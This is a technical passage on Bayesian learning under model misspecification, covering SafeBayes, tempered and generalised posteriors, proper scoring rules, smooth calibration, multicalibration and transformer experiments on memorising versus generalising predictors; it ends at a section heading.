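Grünwald and van Ommen report that when the model class contains the truth, earlier theorems guarantee convergence under very weak conditions for any likelihood exponent below 1, but need much stronger conditions at exactly 1. The situation is similar when misspecification is benign. When it is bad, the exponent may have to be far smaller than 1, and the forecaster does not know how small.

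### SafeBayes

Grünwald proposed an algorithm for choosing the exponent in 2012 and called it SafeBayes. It works as follows.

1. List some candidate exponents. For the main regression experiments, Grünwald and van Ommen used 1, 2^(−1/3), 2^(−2/3) and so on down to 2^(−8), which makes 25 values.
2. For each exponent, go through the data in order. Before each observation, compute the tempered posterior from the observations that came before it.
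3. Work out the log loss of every hypothesis on the new observation, and average these losses using the tempered posterior weights.
4. Add up the averages over all the data, and choose the exponent with the lowest total (the largest one if there is a tie).
5. Compute the tempered posterior from all the data with the chosen exponent.

The third step is the important one. The predictive mixture averages the hypotheses' probabilities and then takes the logarithm, while SafeBayes takes the logarithms first and then averages them. With equal weights on the two coins, the mixture loses 1 bit on any toss, but the coins' average loss is 1.32 bits. SafeBayes in effect scores a single hypothesis drawn at random from the posterior, so the score cannot benefit from different hypotheses' errors cancelling out. No single hypothesis has a lower expected loss than p*. A low total loss therefore means that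 the posterior weight lies on hypotheses that are good individually. In the regression simulations, hypercompression had concealed whether this was so.

Grünwald and van Ommen split the SafeBayes total into two parts. The first is the loss from learning slowly, which rises as the exponent falls. The second is the extra loss from predicting with one hypothesis at a time instead of pooling the hypotheses, and it becomes small once the exponent is below some critical value. The algorithm searches for the largest exponent below that value.

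By the 2012 theorem, this works if the likelihood ratio of any two hypotheses on any observation stays below some fixed bound and the prior gives enough weight to hypotheses close to p*. The weight on hypotheses whose KL divergence exceeds the minimum by any fixed amount then goes to zero with probability one. The theorem applies to an average of the tempered posteriors at every sample size so far, not to the final one. Grünwald and van Ommen call this replacement awkward and suspect that only the proof technique requires it. The bound on likelihood ratios is a bigger restriction. Linear regression with Gaussian noise violates it, so the theorem does not cover their own experiments.

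SafeBayes addresses claim (c), the failure to find the best available predictor, but it doesn't help when that predictor is itself miscalibrated. With the two coins and a true probability of 0.6, the coin at 0.8 has the lower expected loss, so SafeBayes favours an exponent near 1 and the forecaster moves to 0.8 nearly as fast as under ordinary Bayesian updating. If the true coin is fair, both hypotheses lose 1.32 bits a toss on average. Every exponent then has the same expected total loss, so SafeBayes's choice of exponent depends on chance.

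### SafeBayes on the regression data

On the data with half the points at zero, SafeBayes chose an exponent close to 0.4 on most runs. It stayed below 0.5 because the added loss from using single hypotheses rose sharply at about that value. It quickly found the model with the four relevant inputs. It needed about twice as many observations as in the control experiment to reach a given squared error, which is roughly the best possible when half the observations carry almost no information. Unlike standard Bayes, it was hardly affected when the number of available inputs rose from 50 to 100. In the control experiment, where the model class was correct, SafeBayes performed slightly worse than standard Bayes.

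Grünwald and van Ommen also tried a variant that scores a single hypothesis, whose coefficients and variance are the posterior averages. In ridge regression, this variant had lower squared error than the original but overestimated its own error. The original was more reliable, though its squared error still rose for a while before falling. They tried four versions in total. One was uncompetitive, and none of the other three was clearly best.

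These results are good, but the inventor of the method helped design the data. In ridge regression, they also have a simpler explanation. With the prior used there, tempering by η gives the same central predictions as multiplying the ridge penalty by 1/η, so an exponent of 0.25 quadruples the penalty. If the variance is fixed, the one-hypothesis variant chooses the penalty whose forecasts had the smallest squared errors on the data so far. This is similar to cross-validation with squared error, which also worked well on these data. Much of the benefit may therefore come from choosing the exponent by a criterion other than the mixture's log loss.

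With 25 exponents and 100 observations, SafeBayes must compute 2,500 posteriors. That is easy in linear regression, where each posterior has a formula, but hard in models where each one takes hours of sampling.

### Why the likelihood cannot choose the exponent

A Bayesian would naturally put a prior on the exponent η and infer it from the data. In the regression experiments, this amounts to choosing the η at which the predictive mixture has the lowest total log loss. Grünwald and van Ommen found that this total was lowest near η = 1 because the mixture was hypercompressing there.

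The tempered likelihood also cannot be used to choose η when outcomes are discrete. Every likelihood is then below 1, so lowering the exponent always increases it, and the maximum is at η = 0, where the forecaster learns nothing. One can rescale the tempered probabilities so that they sum to one, but η then becomes an ordinary parameter instead of an exponent on the evidence. For example, tempering and rescaling a normal distribution with variance σ² gives a normal distribution with variance σ²/η. Learning η is then the same as learning the noise variance, and the class still assumes that this variance is constant.

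Lee, Liu and Nicholls (2025), in *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference*, agree that one cannot put a joint prior on the exponent η and the other parameters and learn them all from the same data. They hold back part of the data and use only that part to learn η. For prediction, they score the held-out observations one at a time. To estimate the parameter of the best available predictor, they use the joint probability of the whole held-out block. When the block is large, this probability is high if the tempered posterior gives that parameter a high density.

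Their method gives a sound basis for choosing η, and it addresses overconfidence about parameters as well as poor prediction. But the prediction score is still the log loss of the mixture, which had already failed in cross-validation on the regression data, so holding data back does not protect against hypercompression.

### Posteriors built from other losses

A tempered posterior still depends on probabilities. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker went further in 2016 and asked how to update beliefs using any loss at all. Jewson sets out their answer as an optimisation. Among all distributions q over the hypotheses, choose the one that minimises

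(average total loss under q) + KL(q‖prior)

The first term pulls q towards hypotheses that did well on the data and the second keeps it near the prior. To see the solution, let q* be the distribution proportional to prior × exp(−total loss), and let Z be the constant that makes it sum to one. The expression above equals KL(q‖q*) − log Z for every q, so it is smallest when q = q*:

generalised posterior ∝ prior × exp(−total loss)

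With log loss this update is Bayes' rule, and with η times log loss it gives the tempered posterior, also called a Gibbs posterior. The argument does not require a hypothesis to be true, or even to be a probability distribution, so it gives a reason to use Bayes' rule in a misspecified class. But that reason depends on the chosen objective, and someone who cares about squared error has no particular reason to accept an objective built on log loss.

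The KL term is there so that a forecaster who updates on Monday's data, then uses the result as the prior for Tuesday's, ends up with the same result as from one update on both days' data. This works because the two exponentials multiply, exp(−Monday's loss) × exp(−Tuesday's loss). Statisticians also call this property coherence, but it is weaker than coherence as defined at the outset. The tempered coin forecaster has the weaker property and still gives two different probabilities for two heads. SafeBayes lacks even that, because it may choose a different exponent on Tuesday.

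The optimisation does not fix the scale of the loss. Probabilities have to sum to one, which fixes the scale of log loss, but nothing fixes the scale of squared error. Changing the units from metres to centimetres makes the squared error 10,000 times as large. The best hypothesis stays the same, but the posterior around it becomes about a hundred times narrower. A generalised posterior therefore needs an exponent to scale its loss before its width is meaningful, and choosing that exponent raises the same difficulties as before.

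Changing the loss helps when the hypothesis with the lowest log loss is not the best one for the forecaster's real aim. Jiang and Tanner, whose work Jewson reviews, replaced log loss with the misclassification rate in logistic regression and proved that this improves classification under misspecification. Worst-case guarantees often require an exponent of order 1/√n, or about 0.01 for 10,000 observations. That is very cautious, and Grünwald and van Ommen describe SafeBayes as an attempt to find a larger exponent when the data allow it.

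### Outliers and approximate data

Log loss has no upper limit, so one extreme observation can dominate a posterior. Under a bell curve with variance 1, an observation ten standard deviations from the centre has a log loss of about 51 natural-log units, against 0.9 for one at the centre. Robust losses have an upper limit. Lee and colleagues use a family of them indexed by a parameter β, with log loss at β = 1. At β = 2 the loss is minus the density at the observation plus half the integral of the squared density, and the same two observations differ by only 0.4. Robust losses are somewhat less efficient when the model class is correct, because the posterior then leaves out some useful information.

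These losses address misspecification in the tails, but they would probably make the regression failure worse. That failure came from points that lay exactly on the regression line. With the β = 2 loss, the average loss on that dataset falls without limit as the stated variance shrinks to zero. A very narrow curve lowers the loss on the points on the line so much that the other half of the data hardly matters, and the method treats those informative observations as outliers.

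In 2018, Miller and Dunson proposed coarsened posteriors, which condition on the data having fallen close to the observed values instead of exactly on them. A common approximation is a tempered posterior whose exponent falls as data accumulate, so that the total weight of the evidence levels off. This addresses false certainty, but it also means that some uncertainty remains however much data is collected.

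### What a single exponent leaves unchanged

Several recent results limit what tempering can do in ordinary classes with a moderate number of parameters. *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (2024) proves that the exponent η has almost no effect on predictions once the sample is moderately large. For example, if every hypothesis is a normal distribution with variance 1 and an unknown mean, and the prior is flat, then after 1,000 observations the predictive mixture has variance 1 + 1/(1,000η). This is 1.001 for η = 1 and 1.01 for η = 0.1. If the true variance is 4, both forecasts are much too narrow, by nearly the same amount. Finding the exponent that predicts best is then an ill-defined problem, because the predictive loss barely changes with η.

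Lee and colleagues reply that many of the models they care about have nearly as many parameters as observations, so the large-sample result has little bearing on them. Their reply is consistent with the regression simulations, where tempering helped while the posterior was still spread over bad hypotheses but added little after standard Bayes had recovered.

The limit points do not change either. Mildner (2026), in *Asymptotics of Gibbs Posterior Measures on Infinite-Dimensional Hypothesis Spaces*, considers very general classes and dependent data, and shows that if the tempered and ordinary posteriors both converge, they gather at the same hypotheses. Tempering multiplies every hypothesis's long-run loss by the same factor, which leaves the ranking as it was. The exception is the case that SafeBayes was made for, when the conditions for convergence fail at η = 1 but hold at some smaller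 exponent. (The same work contains a counterexample to the rate-of-convergence theorem in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, the 2009 paper on dependent outcomes mentioned earlier.)

Choosing the exponent by checking the fit of the model can also fail. Zafar and Nicholls (2024) proposed simulating new data from the tempered posterior, comparing its log-likelihood with that of the real data, and taking the smallest exponent at which the real data do not look surprisingly unlikely. Le (2026), in *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?*, worked out exactly what this check does in linear regression with normal noise. If the variance is known and the prior on the coefficients is flat, the check gives the same result for every exponent, because tempering widens the posterior without moving its centre. If the variance is unknown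 and has the usual reference prior, the result depends on the exponent but not on the data, so the forecaster could know it before collecting any.

The check typically selects the smallest exponent on the list. In Le's simulations with 80 observations, this was 0.1. The resulting 90% prediction intervals contained 97% to 99% of outcomes and were 1.5 to 1.9 times as wide as those from held-out selection or standard Bayes (η = 1). Standard Bayes intervals had close to 90% coverage even with heavy-tailed or contaminated data. Le's proof covers only these models and priors, so it does not establish whether the check works in the complicated language model on which Zafar and Nicholls had tried it.

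Tempering can correct the width of a credible interval for one parameter, but it can fail badly with two. Suppose two instruments measure two unrelated quantities, and the model class assumes a variance of 1 for both. The true standard deviations are 2 and 0.5. The interval for the first quantity has the correct width at an exponent of ¼ and the interval for the second at an exponent of 4, so no single exponent corrects both.

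Onizuka (2026), in *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence*, compares formulas for making that compromise. Here V and J are the curvature and covariance matrices from the sandwich formula, and tr stands for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Onizuka's basic rule and an older rule that matches Fisher information are:

η = tr(V)/tr(J)

η = tr(V J⁻¹ V)/tr(V)

With one parameter, both formulas reduce to V/J. For the two instruments, however, V has diagonal entries 1 and 1 while J has 4 and ¼, and the formulas give adjustments in opposite directions.

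| Rule | Exponent | Coverage of 95% interval, noisy instrument | Coverage, precise instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Bayes | 1 | 67% | 99.99% |
| Onizuka's basic rule | 0.47 | 85% | nearly 100% |
| Fisher information matching | 2.1 | 50% | 99% |

Onizuka proves that the basic rule never gives a larger exponent than the older one, so the basic rule errs on the side of wide intervals. Here the older rule makes the worse of the two intervals even worse. Onizuka also cites a 2023 comparison by Wu and Martin, who found that no method of choosing the exponent works in every case of severe misspecification.

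Luo, Stephens and colleagues (2021), in *Non-parametric Bayesian inference via loss functions under model misspecification*, give the same warning about individual parameters and avoid the problem by building on the Bayesian bootstrap, which gives every observation a random weight, finds the parameters that minimise the weighted loss, and repeats with fresh weights. The spread of the results shows how much each parameter varies with the data. The method needs no exponent. Jewson reviews other methods that reshape the log-likelihood so that the whole posterior covariance matches the sandwich formula. All of these methods address the uncertainty about the best available predictor, but they do not improve the calibration of its forecasts.

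### Averaging over data sets and scoring the mixture

A suitable mixture of the two coins predicts 0.6. None of the methods so far would lead the two-coin forecaster to that prediction in the long run, because they always end up putting almost all the weight on one coin.

A bagged posterior, which Huggins and Miller advocate in the paper with the whale comparison, makes the weights less extreme. The forecaster draws many data sets of the original size by resampling the observations with replacement, computes an ordinary posterior for each, and averages the posteriors. If 55 of 100 tosses landed heads, about a sixth of the resampled sets contain no more heads than tails, and the average weight on the 0.8 coin is about 84% instead of nearly 100%.

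Stacking chooses the weights that give the mixture of models the best score on data the models were not fitted to. Two fixed coins have no parameters to fit, so stacking picks the mixture with the highest likelihood. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, it puts two thirds of the weight on the 0.8 coin and one third on the other, giving a forecast of 0.6.

McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, carry the same idea over to a whole distribution of hypotheses with a prior. The ordinary posterior minimises

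Σᵢ average over q of [−log p(zᵢ)] + KL(q‖prior)

and theirs minimises

Σᵢ −log [average over q of p(zᵢ)] + KL(q‖prior)

The only change is the order of the logarithm and the average. This order also matters in SafeBayes, which reverses it so that pooling the errors of several hypotheses doesn't improve their score. The table gives each method's forecast for the two-coin forecaster after four possible sets of tosses.

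| Method | 55 heads in 100 | 5,050 in 10,000 | 60 in 100 | 6,000 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Bayes | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Tempered, η = 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Bagged | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Stacked or predictively oriented | 0.55 | 0.505 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Bagging addresses false certainty between equally wrong hypotheses and, unlike a fixed exponent, still works with 10,000 tosses. It does not help when one wrong hypothesis is clearly better than the other. Scoring the mixture addresses the miscalibration itself, at least in this example.

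McLatchie and colleagues prove that their posterior converges to the best mixture, and that it predicts better than ordinary and generalised posteriors when the model class is misspecified. If the class contains the truth, their posterior concentrates on it, as the ordinary posterior does. Otherwise it stays spread out however much data there is. They interpret a hypothesis's weight as roughly the share of the data that it describes best, not the probability that it is true. Such weights would therefore be of little use for working out which evolutionary tree is the real one.

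The method can do no better than the best available mixture. If the forecaster considered only coins of 0.7 and 0.8 and the truth were 0.6, the best mixture would put all its weight on 0.7. The score also matters. In Grünwald and Langford's example with three classifiers, log loss would lead a predictively oriented posterior toward the mixture that classifies worse than any of the three alone. McLatchie and colleagues allow any proper scoring rule in place of log loss, so a forecaster with a different aim can choose a score that suits it better.

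Each observation's contribution depends on the whole mixture, so there is no simple rule for updating the previous posterior with a new observation, and the weaker kind of coherence is also lost. Sampling takes a lot of computation because the posterior has no explicit formula. *Gibbs representations of predictively oriented posteriors* (McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues, 2026) derives an approximation that standard sampling programs can handle.

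Comparing the two kinds of posterior can also help detect misspecification. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (Liu, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) computes both with nearly the same code. For the predictively oriented posterior, it multiplies each observation's pull on a hypothesis by the ratio of the observation's probability under that hypothesis to its probability under the mixture, so a hypothesis responds mainly to the observations it explains well. If the model class is right, the predictions of both posteriors should converge to the truth, so a large difference between them is a sign of misspecification. Liu and colleagues turn this into a formal test by simulating data from the fitted model to see how large a difference chance alone would produce. In a study of seismic waves, where such simulations would take too long, plotting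 the two posteriors side by side was enough to tell a correct model from one with the sensors in the wrong places.

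## What proper scoring rules guarantee about calibration

Tempering and related methods mostly change how a forecaster combines hypotheses. Another suggestion is to choose among hypotheses with a proper scoring rule, a loss whose expected value is smallest when the forecaster reports the true probabilities. Propriety alone is not enough to fix the problem, because log loss is already proper and the miscalibrated predictors described so far won on it.

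### Log loss and the Brier score

Suppose a forecaster gives probability q to an event, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The two best-known proper scores are log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, and the Brier score, which is (y − q)². If the true chance is p, reporting q instead of p raises the expected log loss by the KL divergence and the expected Brier score by (p − q)². Both amounts are zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so reporting p gives the lowest expected score.

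A learner, however, can choose only from its hypothesis class. If the class lacks the true probabilities, minimising a proper score selects the member with the smallest expected loss, whether or not it is calibrated. Switching to another proper score need not help. The overconfident forecaster described earlier, who said 0.99 and 0.01 for events with chances of 0.9 and 0.1, beats the calibrated constant forecast of 0.5 on the Brier score (0.098 to 0.25) as well as on log loss. The Brier score also penalises exaggeration less heavily than log loss does. Forecasts of 1 and 0 for the same events would have an infinite expected log loss but a Brier score of only 0.10.

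### When proper scores disagree

In this example, an event has a probability of 0.05, and two forecasts wrongly put it at 0.001 and 0.2. The table gives each forecast's expected excess loss, with log loss in nats (natural-log units).

| Forecast | Excess Brier score | Excess log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0024 | 0.148 |
| 0.2 | 0.0225 | 0.094 |

The forecast of 0.001 has a better Brier score than the forecast of 0.2, but a worse log loss. If these two forecasts make up the whole hypothesis class, a standard Bayesian posterior concentrates on 0.2, while a generalised posterior built from the Brier score concentrates on 0.001. After 10,000 cases, each posterior puts almost all its weight on one forecast, and neither forecast is calibrated.

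The two scores disagree because they give different weight to different uses of a forecast. Suppose people can buy protection against the event, at a price stated as a fraction of the damage it would do. Buying is worth it when the chance of the event exceeds the price. At a price of 1%, someone who trusts the forecast of 0.001 wrongly declines and loses 4% of the damage on average. At a price of 15%, someone who trusts the forecast of 0.2 wrongly buys and loses 10% on average. Each score is equivalent to adding up such losses over all possible prices, with some weight on each price. The Brier score weights every price equally. Log loss weights a price c in proportion to 1/(c(1 − c)), so prices close to 0 or 1 count for much more.

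Patton (2020), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, proves that all proper scores rank two forecasters the same way if both models are correct, neither contains estimation error, and one forecaster has all the information that the other has. If any of these conditions fails, the ranking can depend on the score. This can happen even when both forecasters use their information perfectly, for instance if one sees a weak signal every day and the other sees a strong signal of rare crises.

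One of Patton's simulations imitates daily stock returns, which have a long tail of large losses. One forecast was a normal curve with its variance estimated from the past 100 days. The other was the distribution of those 100 returns, which is more flexible but noisier. The normal curve scored better when the scoring rule weighted both tails equally, and the distribution of past returns scored better when the rule put most of its weight on large losses.

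Patton also compared 136 quarterly forecasts of US inflation from a survey of professionals with those from a survey of consumers. The professionals did slightly better on squared error, but the consumers did better on some losses that penalize over- and under-prediction unequally. The true mean is the best forecast under all of these losses.

When a model is wrong, the choice of score also affects what it learns, and therefore which predictor counts as the best available. In another of Patton's examples, the outcome is the square of an input plus noise, but the forecaster fits a straight line. Squared error gives a slope of 2. Two other losses, which the true mean would also minimise, give slopes of 1 and 4. Jewson makes the same point about posteriors built from different proper scores, which settle on different parameters when the model is wrong.

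### Calibration as the absence of easy corrections

Changing the proper score may just select a different wrong forecast, so a better question is what the hypothesis class must contain for the selected predictor to be calibrated. Błasiok and colleagues start from the result that, under any strictly proper score (one that only the true probabilities minimise), a predictor is perfectly calibrated if and only if no relabelling of its forecasts lowers its expected loss. A relabelling replaces each forecast with a number that depends only on that forecast. If the event happens in a fraction w of the cases with forecast v, the best replacement for v is w, so relabelling lowers the loss on those cases only when w differs from v. Relabelling the overconfident forecaster's 0.99 as 0.9 and 0.01 as 0.1 lowers its log loss by 0.21 bits per case, which is the entire miscalibration part of that loss.

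Real predictors are at best nearly calibrated, and they cannot make every conceivable relabelling. The main theorem therefore allows only gentle adjustments, which add a correction η(v) to each forecast v. The correction may not change faster than the forecast does:

|η(u) − η(v)| ≤ |u − v|

Write f for the forecast and E for an average over cases. The adjustment gap, which Błasiok and colleagues call the post-processing gap, is the most that such a correction can reduce the Brier score:

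gap = E[(y − f)²] − min E[(y − f − η(f))²]

The minimum is over gentle corrections that keep the forecast between 0 and 1. The smooth calibration error is

smCE = max E[(y − f) η(f)]

where the maximum is over functions η that obey the same limit on their rate of change and stay between −1 and 1. It is large when outcomes consistently exceed or fall short of the forecasts over some range. A forecaster who always says 0.6 for an event with a chance of one half has a smooth calibration error of 0.1. The theorem is

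smCE² ≤ gap ≤ 2 smCE

so if either quantity is near zero, the other is too.

The proof takes a few lines of algebra. Expanding the square shows that a correction η reduces the Brier score by

2 E[(y − f) η(f)] − E[η(f)²]

The first term is at most 2 smCE and the second can only reduce the total, which gives the upper bound. For the lower bound, let η be any function allowed in the definition of smCE, and let β = E[(y − f) η(f)]. Adding βη(f) to the forecast reduces the loss by at least 2β² − β² = β², because η² never exceeds 1. Clipping the adjusted forecast to [0, 1] cannot increase the loss. Choosing the η that gives the largest β completes the proof.

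For log loss, Błasiok and colleagues apply the correction to the log odds, ln [f/(1 − f)], which a network usually computes just before its final probability. If no gentle correction that changes the log odds by at most 4 in either direction can reduce the loss by more than g nats per case, the smooth calibration error is at most √(g/2). This guarantee is fairly loose because of the square root. Even if the largest possible reduction is only 0.001 nats per case, the bound allows an error of 0.022.

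A forecaster can have a very small smooth calibration error and still lead people to bad decisions. Suppose an event happens in half of all cases, and a forecaster says 0.499 whenever it is going to happen and 0.501 whenever it is not. The smooth calibration error is only 0.0005, since moving every forecast to 0.5 would make it calibrated. But someone who acts whenever the forecast exceeds 0.5 is wrong every time, and would be right every time if the two forecasts were swapped. In *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated*, Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2026) prove that this can happen at any positive smooth calibration error, however small. One remedy they analyse is to add a little random noise to the forecasts before acting on them. In this example, the noise would make the decisions right about half the time, as they would be with a constant forecast of 0.5.

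### Classes that contain their own corrections

The theorem holds if the hypothesis class contains corrected versions of its own members, even if it does not contain the truth. Decision trees meet this condition because changing the numbers in the leaves can produce any relabelling, so a tree too shallow to represent the truth is still calibrated if it minimises expected loss. The class with coins of 0.2 and 0.8 does not meet the condition because it cannot turn 0.8 into 0.6.

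A neural network can make many such corrections with a few extra layers. Błasiok and colleagues study learners that minimise expected squared loss plus λ times a measure of complexity. They prove that if the class of predictors contains all gentle adjustments of its members, and each adjustment adds at most 1 to the complexity, then the selected predictor has a smooth calibration error of at most √λ. For λ = 0.0001, this bound is 0.01.

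For real networks, the argument is informal. If a simple correction would noticeably lower the loss, further training or an added layer would probably have made that correction already. Błasiok and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof that gradient descent behaves this way. The argument is plausible because training only has to make these simple corrections, which is much easier than finding the best network overall.

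In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extend the theorem to language models, which give probabilities to whole passages of text. They group passages that express the same answer and add up their probabilities. The model's confidence in its most likely answer is calibrated exactly when no adjustment based on that confidence would lower its log loss. But a language model produces text piece by piece, so it must begin the adjustment with its first word. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small additional circuit can do this if the network can already compute the probability that it will end up at that answer. This probability is easier to compute for a question about a capital city than for a long calculation, so a network may be able to adjust its confidence on some questions but not on others.

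All these results concern expected loss on the distribution that generates the cases, whereas training minimises loss on a finite sample. Błasiok and colleagues use this difference to explain why an earlier generation of image classifiers was badly calibrated. Those networks fitted small training sets perfectly, so no adjustment to their predictions could lower the training loss, though many adjustments would have lowered the loss on new images.

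Fujisawa and Futami (2025), in *L₂-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error*, work out a version for finite data. With n training examples, the following bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

smCE ≤ √(λ + optimisation error) + 6R + √[ln (1/δ)/(2n)]

Here λ is the strength of a penalty on large functions, and the optimisation error is how far from the minimum training stopped. R measures how closely the class can match random labels. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the last term is only 0.012. But for a class flexible enough to match any labels, R is one half and the bound exceeds 3, although the error cannot exceed 1. The bound therefore guarantees nothing about a network that could memorise its training set.

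Fujisawa and Futami also show that the assumption about corrections often fails. They study kernel methods, which predict from a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples. For one standard measure of similarity, the class contains its own corrections when there is one input variable but not when there are several. They still obtain a guarantee when the assumption fails, but the error falls more slowly with more data.

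A change in the distribution is a separate problem, because a model with low loss over all the training data may still benefit from a correction on one particular kind of question. Nakkiran and colleagues note that their explanation requires that no easy correction would improve the model on any individual test set. They assume this holds if the test questions resemble a reasonably large part of the training data.

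### Recalibration after training

If a class lacks the corrections it needs, a forecaster can add them afterwards by recalibration, which fits an adjustment to cases held out from training. If a forecaster always gives 0.8 as the probability of heads for a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, the adjustment replaces 0.8 with the observed frequency. A thousand held-out tosses would usually put the new forecast within 0.03 of the truth. None of the tempered posteriors for the two coins could come that close in the long run.

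Two common methods for neural networks are Platt scaling, which multiplies the log odds by one number and adds another, and temperature scaling, which divides the log odds by a single number. Both fit these numbers by minimising log loss on the held-out cases. Unlike tempering, temperature scaling changes the forecasts directly and leaves the weights on hypotheses unchanged. Dividing the overconfident forecaster's log odds by 2.1 turns 0.99 into 0.9 and 0.01 into 0.1, which fully corrects its overconfidence.

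Such simple formulas cannot correct every fault. In the logistic regression described earlier, a sloped curve with low log loss was badly miscalibrated. Platt scaling cannot improve that curve, because it turns one logistic curve into another and training has already picked the best such curve. Replacing the forecasts in each narrow band with the frequency observed there would nearly remove the miscalibration, but it needs more data. An adjustment that uses only the forecast cannot add information the forecast lacks, so a constant forecast of 0.5 remains constant.

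### Calibration within groups

A predictor can be calibrated on average while making large errors that an observer could identify in advance. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, found this in a predictor that estimates whether a language model's answers are correct. For answers about computer security that it rated between 70% and 80%, its average confidence was 76.1% and the accuracy was 74.7%. But accuracy was only 50.0% when the model's written reasoning had considered several plausible answers and 90.6% when it had not, even though the predictor gave both groups almost the same confidence.

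Multicalibration requires calibration within every group on a chosen list, and the groups may overlap. A common algorithm finds the combination of group and forecast value where a correction would lower the Brier score the most, replaces the forecast there with the observed frequency, and repeats until only small errors remain. Each step lowers the Brier score by the share of cases affected times the square of the correction, so the process must end.

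Fedorova and colleagues started from a list of topics and added groups based on features of the reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty. Adding these groups reduced the Brier score on new answers by 4.5% to 15.0% across four sets of questions, compared with using topics alone. They also proved that additional groups can help only if they reveal errors hidden within the existing groups.

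The stronger requirement can need much more data. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, reaching an error of ε takes about ε⁻³ examples, compared with ε⁻² for calibration on average. For an error of 1%, that is about a million examples instead of ten thousand, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If the number of groups is fixed as ε shrinks, the rate returns to ε⁻². However, 20 overlapping groups can divide the cases into up to about a million cells, and the simplest method has to estimate a frequency in each.

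Predicting several related quantities is harder still. Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) show in *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* that multicalibrating both a mean and a variance takes about ε⁻⁴ examples. These are worst-case results, and ordinary data may require fewer examples.

Large networks may satisfy part of the requirement without a separate repair. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) uses the same argument as the theorem on adjustments. If a correction based on both the input and the forecast reveals an error of size β, applying it lowers the squared loss by at least β². A somewhat larger network can include the correction. Since squared loss cannot fall below zero, large reductions can occur at only a limited number of network sizes. At the other sizes, a network with nearly the lowest loss possible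 for its size is approximately multicalibrated for all groups that a much smaller network can identify. Unlike the theorem on adjustments, this result assumes that training gets close to that lowest loss.

Evidence from working systems also suggests that miscalibration is often due more to the hypothesis class than to the loss. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method used at Meta that corrects a trained model by minimising log loss *further*. The method fits decision trees to the original inputs and the model's forecast, then repeats this with the updated forecasts. In live comparisons it significantly outperformed Platt scaling on 24 of 27 models. Across more than 120 models, it improved log loss on 88.7% and a standard measure of calibration error on 86.0%.

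Further fitting also brings back the risk of lucky fits. A finite sample may contain no events among the cases with the lowest forecasts, even if their true chance is positive. A tree can then raise the likelihood by pushing those forecasts towards zero. Tax and colleagues limit this by restricting how finely the trees can divide cases with extreme forecasts, and they stop fitting when log loss on held-out data begins to rise.

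Other comparisons gave more mixed results. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) tested corrections for language models that compare pairs of responses, and a correction using MCGrad matched or beat Platt scaling and temperature scaling on every data set. But *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) found those two simple methods hard to beat on a model that classifies online comments. Its own multicalibration method helped most on subgroup-level measures.

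Calibration within groups can also help a forecaster stay calibrated when the distribution changes. In the example with two kinds of case, a forecaster who forecasts 0.9 for one kind and 0.1 for the other remains calibrated however the mix of cases changes, unlike one who always forecasts 0.5. If the chances within a kind change, the forecaster may no longer be calibrated and needs new data to correct the forecasts.

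## Experiments on which prediction strategy a transformer learns

Training a neural network adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to lower a loss, rather than choosing from an explicit list of hypotheses. The trained network may use any of several strategies for turning inputs into predictions. To see which strategy it learns, researchers have built small problems for which they can write down the competing strategies exactly. They train transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict the next item in a sequence from the items before it.

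### Two Bayesian strategies for the same urns

Suppose each training sequence is a series of draws, with replacement, from one of two urns, one 20% red and the other 80% red. The network has to predict each draw from the earlier ones, without a label identifying the urn.

The *memorising predictor* assumes that the training urns are the only ones that exist, and uses Bayes' rule to work out which of them produced the sequence. The *generalising predictor* assumes that an urn can have any red share from 0 to 1, with all shares equally likely in advance. That is the wider distribution from which an experimenter might have picked the two urns. After r reds in n draws, the generalising predictor gives another red a probability of

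(r + 1)/(n + 2)

| Draws so far | Memorising predictor | Generalising predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 red in 1 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| 8 reds in 10 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 55 reds in 100 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| 45 reds in 100 | 0.20 | 0.45 |

Both predictors are exactly Bayesian and therefore coherent. The memorising predictor is the earlier two-coin forecaster with urns in place of coins. It is calibrated on the training urns, where no predictor has a lower expected log loss, so enough training should favour it. On a new urn that is half red, it wrongly comes to assign almost all its probability to one training urn, as the two-coin forecaster did with a fair coin. The generalising predictor's probability of red settles near 0.5.

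This is the clearest case of the problem, because the memorising predictor has the right noise model and is not selected because of chance fits. Its only false assumption is that no other urns exist, and nothing in the training data contradicts it. The case is milder than the earlier counterexamples, since the predictor becomes miscalibrated only when the distribution changes.

Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, trained a small transformer on almost exactly this problem, using coins with heads probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. They trained a second transformer on coins with every possible bias. On sequences from the 0.2 and 0.8 coins, the first transformer's total loss over 256 predictions was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. The difference between the two exact Bayesian predictors was 2.290 bits.

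Memorising gains less than 0.01 bits per prediction on the training coins. On a fair coin, the memorising predictor would lose about 68 bits more than the generalising one over 256 predictions, but training doesn't penalise this loss because the training data include no fair coin.

### From measured loss to calibration

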